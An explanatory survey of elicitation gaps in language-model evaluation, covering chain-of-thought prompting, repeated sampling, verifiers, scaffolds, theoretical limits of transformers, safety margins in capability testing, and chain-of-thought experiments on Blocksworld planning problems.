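# Tasks on which prompting and scaffolding yield little capability gain

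## Elicitation gaps and the methods meant to close them

Developers, researchers and regulators find out what a language model can do mainly by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, how much text the model may write before answering, how many attempts it gets, and the software that connects it to tools. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task. A modest amount of elicitation doubles the score on some tasks, but on others, including certain planning problems and multi-step puzzles, even a lot of it adds almost nothing and occasionally lowers the score.

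### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model solves a benchmark problem, it has shown that it can, unless it guessed luckily or had memorized the answer from its training data, but a failure shows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. A different set-up might have turned some of the failures into successes, so the benchmark score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

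The true figure can be far above the bound. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model, on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software. The model scored 33% with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, mentions a more extreme case from cybersecurity, in which tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on one benchmark by up to 20 times.

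The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a model was measured at and the best score it could reach with better elicitation. Write $S(e)$ for the model's score on a set of tasks under elicitation method $e$, $e_0$ for the method the tester used, and $E$ for all possible methods. Then

$$G = \max_{e \in E} S(e) - S(e_0).$$

Nobody can compute $G$, because $E$ includes prompts nobody has written and programs nobody has thought of. Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain prompt, and a tester then tries three other methods and gets 42%, 39% and 47%. The observed gap is 7 points, though the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Apart from noise, the true gap is at least 7 points and could in principle be as large as 60. Failed attempts to raise a score therefore never prove that the gap is small, but they do make a small gap more likely, especially if the attempts were varied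 and competent.

The Google DeepMind paper says testers should look for the score that a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of prompting, extra computation or fine-tuning (a short round of additional training). It also acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a score, and it leaves open how much effort testers should make. In practice, the limit is often staff time. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the software around two of the models in its work on the length of tasks AI can complete, and still treats the results as lower bounds.

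Many papers publish scores without even describing $e_0$. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether the mode was on. About half of all abstracts nonetheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about only one test configuration. This applies especially to negative claims, because a reader who sees "models fail at this task" cannot tell whether the cause is a limit of the model or a weak prompt.

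### Three families of method

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its initial training and sorts them into five categories. Two of these, teaching a model to use tools and preparing better data for fine-tuning, mostly involve more training. The other three can leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged.

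The easiest of these methods is to change the prompt. A tester can put a few solved examples before the question, or ask for a *chain of thought*, meaning intermediate reasoning written out before the answer. For example, a model asked what 12 pens cost at 3 for £2 could answer "£8" at once, or it could first write "12 pens make 4 groups of 3, and 4 times £2 is £8". Writing the steps lets the model use its intermediate results, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this multiplies the computation per answer by up to ten. Many current systems are *reasoning models*, which developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. A tester who asks these models to work step by step is asking for something they already do.

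*Repeated sampling* puts the same question to a model many times and uses a rule to pick one of the answers, which vary because the model's output is partly random. The simplest rule is a majority vote over the final answers, which researchers call *self-consistency* when the samples are chains of thought. If fifty attempts at a sum give 5 and twenty give 4, the system submits 5. The alternative is to use a *verifier*, which is anything that judges whether an answer is correct, such as a test suite, a plan checker or another model. Voting fails if the most common answer is wrong. Using a verifier can also fail, because it may not recognize a correct answer among the samples.

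A *scaffold*, often called a harness, is the program around a model that supplies tools, prompts, memory and control flow. The basic version is the agent loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or the budget runs out. More complex scaffolds add parts such as a planner that splits the job into subtasks, a critic that comments on failed attempts, or a memory that stores notes for later steps.

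A scaffold called Tree of Thoughts is a small-scale example of the idea. One of its test problems is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the scaffold prompts the model for several possible first moves. One is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 6, 9 and 13. The scaffold then prompts the model to rate whether each set of remaining numbers can still reach 24, and continues from the promising ones. This set can, because 13 − 9 = 4 and 6 × 4 = 24. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the scaffold probably costs more than 100 times as much as a single chain of thought. The example suggests that the families overlap, since this scaffold draws many samples, uses special prompts and relies on the model as its own verifier.

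### The compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics benchmark are hard to compare with ten on a reading test, so Davidson and colleagues converted every improvement into one unit, the amount of training computation that would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation $C$ uses a given method, and a model without the method would need training computation $C'$ to reach the same performance, the *compute-equivalent gain* is $C'/C$. A gain of 5 means that the method raised the score as much as five times the training computation would have, and a gain of 1 means that it had no effect.

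They searched published results for cases in which a small model with the method beat a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. The ratio of the larger model's training computation to the smaller model's gives a lower bound on the gain.

| Method | Comparison behind the estimate | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer, relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
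| Chain-of-thought prompt | Google's PaLM, 62 billion parameters against 540 billion, on school mathematics problems | about 9 | up to 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | OpenAI's GPT-3, 6 billion parameters against 175 billion, on school mathematics problems | more than 26 | 200 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, on short programming problems | more than 10 | about 80 times |

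Most of the surveyed additions to a finished model were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Their one-off training cost was typically below 1% of the cost of training the original model. Negative results on particular tasks qualify this finding.

Davidson and colleagues give most of the reasons to read their headline figures carefully. They took their data from the papers that introduced the methods, and such papers tend to report benchmarks on which the method works. Where one benchmark offered several comparisons, they generally kept the one with the highest gain. Each headline number therefore describes a task on which the method was already known to help. A number can also be high because larger models happened to do no better on that benchmark, which makes almost any improvement look equivalent to a great deal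 of training. The measure is meaningless where a bare model cannot attempt the task at all, as with much agent work.

Davidson and colleagues' second analysis of chain of thought shows how much the gain depends on the choice of tasks and models. The PaLM models had received too little training data for their size, which inflated the estimate of 9. With a different family of models and eight other datasets, they found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the datasets, which mostly tested knowledge, common sense and reading, with little arithmetic. (On the eighth, the larger model scored below the smaller one, so the gain could not be calculated.) Even in this review, the most favorable survey of the subject, the size of the gain depends on both the method and the task. A model that had learned to call a translation tool did not translate significantly better, and a text-retrieval method that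 gave a gain of 43 on one dataset gave almost none on two others.

The figures are also dated, since they describe models from 2020 to 2023, and developers now train models on much of what prompts and scaffolds used to supply. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that *post-training*, the training a model receives after its initial pass over large amounts of text, now does what scaffolds used to do. Developers reward models for planning, executing and debugging inside a coding loop, so the model can already recover from a failed step or decide when to stop. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises with scaffold complexity at first and then flattens. Both papers present these as ideas to test. If they are right, an elicitation gap can be small because training has already closed it, and not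 only because the task is beyond the model.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A method can also appear useless because of where the tasks sit relative to the model's ability. Take ten equally hard tasks, and a method that doubles the odds of success on every one of them. If the model starts at even odds, it solves 5 tasks on average without the method and 6.7 with it. Now make the tasks so hard that the model has a 1% chance on each. The same method lifts the average from 0.1 tasks to 0.2, and most testers will see zero out of ten both times. This is a *floor effect*: nearly every task is out of reach, so no gain shows. With easy tasks, on which the model starts at 99%, the average goes from 9.9 to 9.95. That is a *ceiling effect*: nearly every task is already solved. (Ten tasks are few in any case. At even odds, chance alone moves the count by about 1.6 tasks from run to run, nearly as much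 as the real gain of 1.7.)

Ceiling and floor effects have different consequences for the elicitation gap. A model that scores 97% on a benchmark has a gap of at most 3 points there, though this doesn't show how large the gap is on harder tasks of the same kind. A model that scores 2% could have a gap of 98 points. If a method doesn't raise that score, it may still help the model, but too little for the benchmark to detect, or a different method may succeed. The most informative null result is a score in the middle of the scale that doesn't change under several competent methods, because the score had room to rise or fall.

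*Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tests scaffolds on a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, includes the hypothesis that the gap between scaffolds is smaller for the strongest models than for middling ones. Stronger models may well need less help, but they also have less room to improve on any given benchmark, and the size of the gap alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

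### Safety margins

The size of the gap matters because developers use low scores as evidence of safety. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), such arguments often assume that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot use it to cause harm. A large elicitation gap undermines that assumption, since someone may find a better prompt or scaffold after release.

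The usual remedy is a *safety margin*, or safety buffer. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers treat measured dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and introduce protective measures before those measurements reach the level they consider dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. The European Commission has since included a safety margin in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to a margin that suits the risk and allows for under-elicitation during the assessment and capability improvements after it. Their testers must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model.

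None of this determines how large a buffer should be, and developers have published little about how they choose theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25% on its explanation of how its capability assessments account for later enhancements, and asked for detail on which enhancements and forecasts the buffer was based on. Another weakness is that developers re-test mainly after training events, according to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), so a better scaffold can extend what a system does without triggering a new assessment.

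A single safety margin for all tasks will be too narrow for some and too wide for others. Suppose a developer sets the danger level at 50% on some benchmark and a model scores 30%. If the task resembles software repair, where elicitation has moved a score by nearly 30 points, the model may already be capable of exceeding the danger level. If competent prompting and scaffolding have repeatedly moved scores on the task by only two or three points, a 20-point margin is ample allowance for better elicitation, and a wider one would restrict the model for no benefit. Evidence about where gaps are small would let evaluators focus their effort and caution on tasks where gaps are large. This evidence would justify a narrower margin only for new prompts, samples and scaffolds used with the same weights. Retraining needs a separate allowance because it may raise scores even on tasks where prompting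 does not.

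## What theory says extra reasoning steps, samples and loops can add

Some limits on prompting and scaffolding follow from how a language model computes, and others from elementary probability. Deriving them requires no experiments, but they hold only under assumptions, some of which real models don't meet.

### How written steps add computing power

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, and a longer input gives each layer more parallel work but adds no layers. The model therefore performs the same number of operations in sequence to produce each new token, whether the question is easy or hard.

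Suppose a model is given five cups in a row and a list of instructions, each of which rearranges them. If the model has to name the final order immediately, it can use only one pass through its layers, however long the list is. If it writes down the order after each instruction, each step only has to apply one instruction to the latest order, and a list of 200 instructions gives the model at least 200 passes in sequence. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this a greater "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of written steps.

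Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They proved, assuming a conjecture covered below, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot answer directly once the problem is long enough, unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. If the model writes out its working step by step, five layers of constant width are enough to evaluate expressions of any given length, and four layers are enough for the equations. Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on these tasks and two others. Accuracy mostly stayed below 60% when models answered directly, while models trained on enough worked solutions learned to solve the problems step by step, including some longer than those in training.

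How much power the steps add depends on how many there are. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input, and $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps. $\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set that a conventional computer (formally, a Turing machine) can solve in about $t(n)$ operations, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. So a transformer can carry out any computation of $t$ operations in about $t$ written steps. If $t$ is at least $n$, a conventional computer can solve any problem that a transformer solves in $t$ written steps using not much more than $t^2$ operations.

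With no written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits with a fixed depth and a reasonable number of simple gates can solve. A logarithmic number of steps, roughly ten for an input of a thousand tokens, adds almost nothing, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which it would help. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can track the cups or any other process with a fixed number of possible states. If the number grows as a polynomial of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

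No budget of reasoning steps lets transformers solve every problem. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable budget $r(n)$ of at least $n$ steps, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, transformers can solve some problems with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps that they cannot solve with $r(n)$. The result does not guarantee that any benchmark contains such problems.

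The steps also have to carry intermediate results. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that replacing a model's chain of thought with filler or a restatement of the question limits its accuracy to the best that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on the task, however the model was trained. In the cup problem with 60 possible final orders, that limit is one in 60, the same as guessing. He and colleagues trained small transformers that solved this problem at every length tested, but fell to chance when the chain was erased. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, open reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points. A prompt that only makes a model write more text should therefore add nothing on a task like the cup problem.

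### Limits on composing facts

Many multi-step questions, such as "What is the profession of John's mother?", require a model to look up one fact and use it to look up another. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied a prompt that lists the mothers of $n$ people, then the professions of $n$ people, and ends with such a question. They proved that a single transformer layer cannot answer reliably if the lists are long enough.

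Their argument counts bits. Inside a layer, each of $H$ attention heads passes the position that must produce the answer a weighted average of the other tokens. The average consists of $d$ numbers, plus one for the weighting, each with $p$ bits of precision. At most $H(d+1)p$ bits about the professions can therefore arrive. The list itself may hold $n \log_2 n$ bits, and the layer has to compress it before it has found out who John's mother is. If

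$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p,$$

at least two different lists produce the same message, and the layer must get some question about one of them wrong.

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16-bit precision, the message can hold 66,048 bits, so the theorem guarantees errors from about 5,300 people upward. At twice that number, the guaranteed error rate is at least 18%. It never exceeds one third, because the theorem's lower bound is $R/(3n\log_2 n)$, where $R$ is the shortfall in bits.

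Written steps make the two-link case easy, because the model can write "John's mother is Helen" and then look up Helen. For longer cascades, Peng and colleagues proved that a single layer needs a number of written steps at least proportional to $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ to apply a function repeatedly. The cascade in their proof grows at the same rate, so the number of written steps must grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

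Peng and colleagues acknowledge that both proofs apply only to models with one layer, while real models have dozens. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to $L$ layers by treating each layer as one round of messages between people who each hold part of the prompt, and proves that a longer composition task is hard for such a model. A different argument by Peng and colleagues covers any fixed number of layers. One pass through a transformer needs an amount of working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If a standard conjecture holds, that is too little to decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links, or to work out the output of a large logic circuit. Peng and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models get worse at multi-step puzzles as the number of steps rises, but they call such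 results "mere warnings" because nobody knows the problem size at which the limit starts to apply.

For models that do write out their reasoning, researchers know few lower bounds on the number of steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, found several for a simplified transformer in which each head reads one token instead of averaging over many. As *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarizes them, the number of steps needed to multiply two numbers, find a median, or decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones grows at least in proportion to the input's length. For the route problem, it grows at least in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. If a tester's token limit is below such a bound, a better-worded prompt can't compensate for the missing steps.

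### Which limits depend on conjectures

Several of these proofs rely on conjectures about complexity classes. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so it allows slightly more sequential work than TC⁰. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. NL also allows the computer to make lucky guesses, and the route problem is among the hardest in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that these classes differ and that P is larger than L.

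| Result | Transformers it covers | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Composing two functions fails on long lists (Peng and colleagues) | One layer, direct answer | None |
| Repeated composition needs ever more steps (Peng and colleagues) | One layer, written steps | None |
| Multiplication and median need steps in proportion to input length (Amiri and colleagues) | Hard attention, written steps | None |
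| Larger step budgets solve more problems (Le and colleagues) | At least $n$ written steps | None |
| Direct answers fail on arithmetic and equations (Feng and colleagues) | Any fixed number of layers | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A linear number of steps adds power (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Any fixed number of layers | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Direct answers fail on the route problem (Peng and colleagues) | Any fixed number of layers | L ≠ NL |
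| Direct answers fail on evaluating circuits (Peng and colleagues) | Any fixed number of layers | L ≠ P |

He and colleagues proved their ceiling theorem without relying on any conjecture, but the one-in-60 figure for the cups assumes the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The cups problem is among the hardest in NC¹, so if the two classes were equal, some fixed-depth circuit would solve it every time.

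None of these results relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as many other hardness proofs did. ETH was the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not make any of the classes in the table equal. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results OpenAI had released by October 7, includes a proof about logarithmic memory and randomness, but its theoretical computer science list has nothing on TC⁰ against NC¹ or L against NL. Still, the refutation of ETH is a reason to keep the table's conditional rows separate from the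 others.

### Drawing more samples

The arithmetic of repeated sampling needs no theory of transformers. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If the chance $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt is 0.01, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. If $p$ is 0.0001, they give about a 1% chance, and reaching 50% takes roughly 6,900 attempts. Both problems would look the same to a tester who tried each once or twice. One failed attempt is therefore only weak evidence about what sampling could do, and a hundred failed attempts are much stronger evidence.

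Attempts are independent if the tester sends the same prompt afresh each time, but the formula also requires each problem's own $p$ rather than a benchmark average. If a model solves half the problems with probability 0.02 per attempt and never solves the other half, its average is 0.01. A hundred attempts per problem would then solve about 43% of the problems, not the 63% that the formula gives for $p = 0.01$. Any spread in difficulty makes the true figure lower than the average implies, so measuring a sampling curve requires tracking each problem separately.

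More samples also can't substitute for a longer chain. The limit that He and colleagues proved applies to any fixed number of passes through the model, so a vote among a fixed number of direct answers to the cup problem still does no better than guessing. Pass@100 would still be 81%, because a hundred random guesses among 60 orders usually include the right one. But identifying the right one requires a checker that can itself follow the list of instructions.

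### Choosing among the samples

A correct answer among the samples helps only if the system picks it. If the system picks by vote and a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, adding samples makes the correct answer less likely to be picked. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered other answers the rest of the time. With 100 samples, the correct answer gets 30 votes on average and the wrong one gets 40. The correct answer gets the most votes only about 10% of the time, down from 30% with a single sample. With 1,000 samples, that happens less than once in 10,000 tries, even though the correct answer almost certainly appears among the samples.

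The same arithmetic favors the model if the two percentages are swapped. As the number of samples grows, voting comes to solve exactly the problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. The benchmark score therefore levels off at the share of such problems, which may be higher or lower than the single-sample score.

A verifier can rescue a rare correct answer, but it must seldom accept wrong ones. Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Among the accepted answers, the share that is correct is

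$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

If $p = 0.05$, $f = 0.05$ and the verifier accepts every correct answer, then out of 1,000 samples it accepts 50 correct answers and about 48 wrong ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong. Drawing 10,000 samples doesn't change that proportion, because the expected numbers of correct and wrong acceptances grow at the same rate.

Harder problems need a stricter verifier. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, a verifier can accept about one wrong answer in 170 if $p$, the chance that a sampled answer is correct, is 0.05, but only about one in 9,000 if $p$ is 0.001. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false acceptances cap the accuracy of resampling at any budget. They found this effect on short programming problems whose tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. A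 weaker model writes more wrong programs for every right one, so resampling it until a program passes the tests cannot match the accuracy of a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

The formula assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. This is often false, particularly when the verifier is another copy of the same model, because whatever caused the model to make a mistake may also cause the copy to accept it. The relevant value of $f$ is the one for the wrong answers the model actually gives.

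### Errors that compound

Long tasks have a different problem, which is that a run can fail at any of its steps. If a task has $n$ steps and a model gets each one right with probability $q$, the run succeeds with probability $q^n$. Half of runs fail by the point where $q^n = 1/2$, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln q} \approx \frac{0.693}{1-q}.$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 99.9% accuracy this rises to about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the typical error-free run about ten times longer, so small improvements in a model that is already accurate can let it complete much longer tasks.

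A floor effect can hide such improvements. If a better prompt raises the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5%, the task length at which half of attempts succeed doubles from 69 steps to 138. But on a task of 1,000 steps, the success rate only rises from almost zero to 0.7%.

The same arithmetic applies to a chain of thought. The results on computing power assume a model that carries out every step correctly. A real model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete a 500-step chain without an error about 61% of the time. A longer chain makes harder problems possible but also adds chances for error. *Reasoning about Reasoning* cites a finding that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific questions, though this may be because models write more when questions are harder.

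The formula rests on two assumptions that don't hold in real runs. One is that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. An early mistake can mislead a model at later steps, which makes long runs worse than the formula predicts. Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If a model never errs on half its tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the rest, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but about half of all runs complete 693 steps without an error, while the formula predicts 0.1%. Accuracy on short runs is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on long ones unless the tester knows how the errors cluster.

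The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from an error. Designers build agent loops largely to let it recover, for instance by running the tests after each change and showing the model any failures. If the loop catches and repairs a fraction $c$ of errors, the effective error rate per step falls from $1-q$ to $(1-q)(1-c)$. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after 69 steps without a loop, about 77 with a loop that repairs a tenth of errors, and about 693 with one that repairs nine-tenths. A loop can also do harm if it reports errors that aren't there and the model changes correct work in response.

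A loop adds computing power much as a chain of thought does, by feeding text back into the model. It can also bring in outside information, such as the output of a program or the contents of a file. A critic that rereads the same text with the same model adds no outside information, so a large $c$ is less likely.

### Where theory predicts little gain

Written reasoning should add little when a question takes no sequential work to answer. For example, a model has either learned a person's birthplace or not. This fits the small gains Davidson and colleagues calculated on tests of knowledge and reading. Written reasoning should also add little when the model already writes as many steps as the problem needs, as reasoning models often do, or when the problem needs more steps than the budget allows.

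Repeated sampling should fail where $p$ is much smaller than $1/k$. Voting adds nothing where the model's most common answer is wrong. A verifier adds little where it accepts wrong answers at almost the same rate as correct ones ($f$ close to $a$). Even a much more selective verifier accepts mostly wrong answers where $p$ is far below $f$. A loop should do little for a long task when nothing in it exposes mistakes that the model would otherwise miss.

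A theorem can't settle whether a particular model meets these conditions. The impossibility results cover every possible setting of a model's weights, but only for inputs beyond some unknown length. In the cup problem, a model could in principle combine neighboring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, reducing a thousand instructions to one in ten rounds. Those rounds could fit within a few dozen layers. If a large model fails to track 50 rearrangements without writing anything down, the limit on fixed-depth circuits is not the reason, and different training might help. The refutation of ETH has a similar gap between theory and practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, OpenAI's new algorithm is still an exhaustive search.

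Merrill and Sabharwal, like Feng and colleagues, prove their positive results by constructing weights that work, and some of the constructions use idealized forms of attention. Training may not find those weights, and even if it does, a prompt may not bring out the procedure. The probability formulas apply to any model design, but the values of $p$, $q$, $f$ and $c$ are specific to one model on one task, so testers have to measure them again after each retraining.

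## Experiments with chain-of-thought prompts on planning problems

Planning problems are a good test of chain of thought because they take many dependent steps, and written reasoning should help with those. The first experiments showed almost no gain. Later ones showed large gains on the same kind of problem with different prompts, and the remaining null results come mostly from small models.

### Blocksworld, PDDL and PlanBench

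A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Blocksworld* the actions move blocks around a table. A hand can hold one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block B sits on block A, with block C beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with B at the bottom, A in the middle and C on top. This plan works:

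1. Unstack B from A.
2. Put B on the table.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

Researchers write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation that lists each action's preconditions and effects. For example, the hand must be holding a block to put it down. Afterwards the hand is empty, and the block is on the table with nothing on top of it. A program can therefore check a plan exactly, without a human judge. It applies the actions in order, rejects the plan if a precondition fails, and compares the final state with the goal. It accepts any plan that works, even one nobody anticipated.

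Testers can also make the problems as hard as they like by adding blocks. Three blocks can stand on a table in 13 arrangements, five in 501, and ten in nearly 59 million. A program can generate new problems of any size, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answers in training.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) turned these ideas into a benchmark with 600 Blocksworld problems. It also included obfuscated domains, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects and actions. The rules stay the same, so both versions are equally easy for a conventional planning program. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems after seeing one solved example. When given a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right only 31.8% of the time, which suggests that it often failed to track where the blocks were.

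A companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), tested whether chain of thought would fix this. The solved example in the prompt now described the blocks before and after each action and explained why the action was legal. GPT-4 solved 214 of 600 problems, compared with 206 without the reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. In the domain with misleading names, the count rose from 26 to 54, but 91% of the problems remained unsolved.

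### Five levels of prompt

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) examined whether worked examples teach a model a procedure it can apply to new problems. They tested five kinds of prompt on GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, all long since replaced by newer models.

The most general prompt only added "let's think step by step". A "progression proof" prompt annotated each action as in the companion study and could apply to any PDDL problem. A third prompt demonstrated an algorithm that solves every Blocksworld problem by moving all the blocks to the table, then building the goal towers from the bottom up. A "stacking prompt" covered only *table-to-stack* problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The narrowest prompt covered only table-to-stack problems with the blocks in alphabetical order.

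Stechly and colleagues then compared the first four prompts on the same 261 table-to-stack problems. The problems they generated had towers of 3 to 20 blocks, while the stacking examples in their prompts had only two or three.

| Prompt | Problems it should apply to | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | Any | 3.83% | 19.1% | 9.96% |
| "Let's think step by step" | Any | 4.98% | 21% | 10.34% |
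| Solved Blocksworld examples, no reasoning | Any in Blocksworld | 6.13% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Same examples with progression proof | Any in PDDL | 6.89% | 15.3% | 4.59% |
| Same examples with general algorithm | Any in Blocksworld | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Stacking prompt | Table-to-stack only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised the number of problems it solved only from 10 to 13, while the stacking prompt raised it to about 155. The progression proof lowered Claude's score from 9.96% with no examples to 4.59%. Claude scored 16.4% when given the same examples without the reasoning, which is the fairer comparison.

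Stechly and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps only when the examples are very specific to the problem, and that the models were matching patterns instead of learning a procedure. Their table doesn't support the first claim. The general algorithm prompt covers all of Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 gained about 86% as much from it as from the stacking prompt, and Claude scored higher with it.

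The algorithm prompt also used the same examples as the progression proof, so the difference between 6.89% and 51.3% must come from the written reasoning. The progression proof explains why each action is legal, while the algorithm prompt explains how to choose it. A tester who had tried only the first two kinds of reasoning would have concluded that chain of thought did not help GPT-4 on these problems, and would have missed a gain of more than 45 points.

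Table-to-stack problems are easy for the general algorithm because they have no towers to take apart. Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on the full range of problems it was meant for and found meaningful gains only on the narrowest ranges. The general prompt therefore worked on simple problems but helped much less on harder ones, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems limited the gains more than the generality of the prompt did.

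### Taller towers

The gains also shrank with every prompt as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. Stechly and colleagues took the decline as evidence that the models had not learned the procedure, but accuracy would also decline if a model had learned it and made occasional errors. A tower of $n$ blocks takes $2(n-1)$ actions, so three blocks take 4 and twenty take 38. At 95% accuracy per action, the chance of a perfect plan falls from 81% for three blocks to 14% for twenty.

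Stechly and colleagues tried to rule out accumulated errors as the explanation with a separate arithmetic task, in which the model simplifies a long bracketed expression and every intermediate result is a single digit. Only 118 different one-step calculations can occur, and five models answered all of them correctly. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions, so they argued that accumulated errors were not the cause. This is suggestive, but each step in a long expression also involves finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, and a model that gets every one-step calculation right can still make mistakes in doing so.

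Chain of thought worked very well on another of their tasks. A coin starts heads up, each person in a series either flips it or leaves it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. GPT-4-Turbo scored 56% without written reasoning, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 99% with worked examples. Its accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 30 people, though the original chain-of-thought research had studied only four flips. This matches the theory, since the task is to decide whether the number of flips is odd or even, and the chain supplies one written step per person. Accuracy was still 97% when the worked examples contained incorrect reasoning, so the examples apparently taught the model little and instead prompted it to use a procedure it already had.

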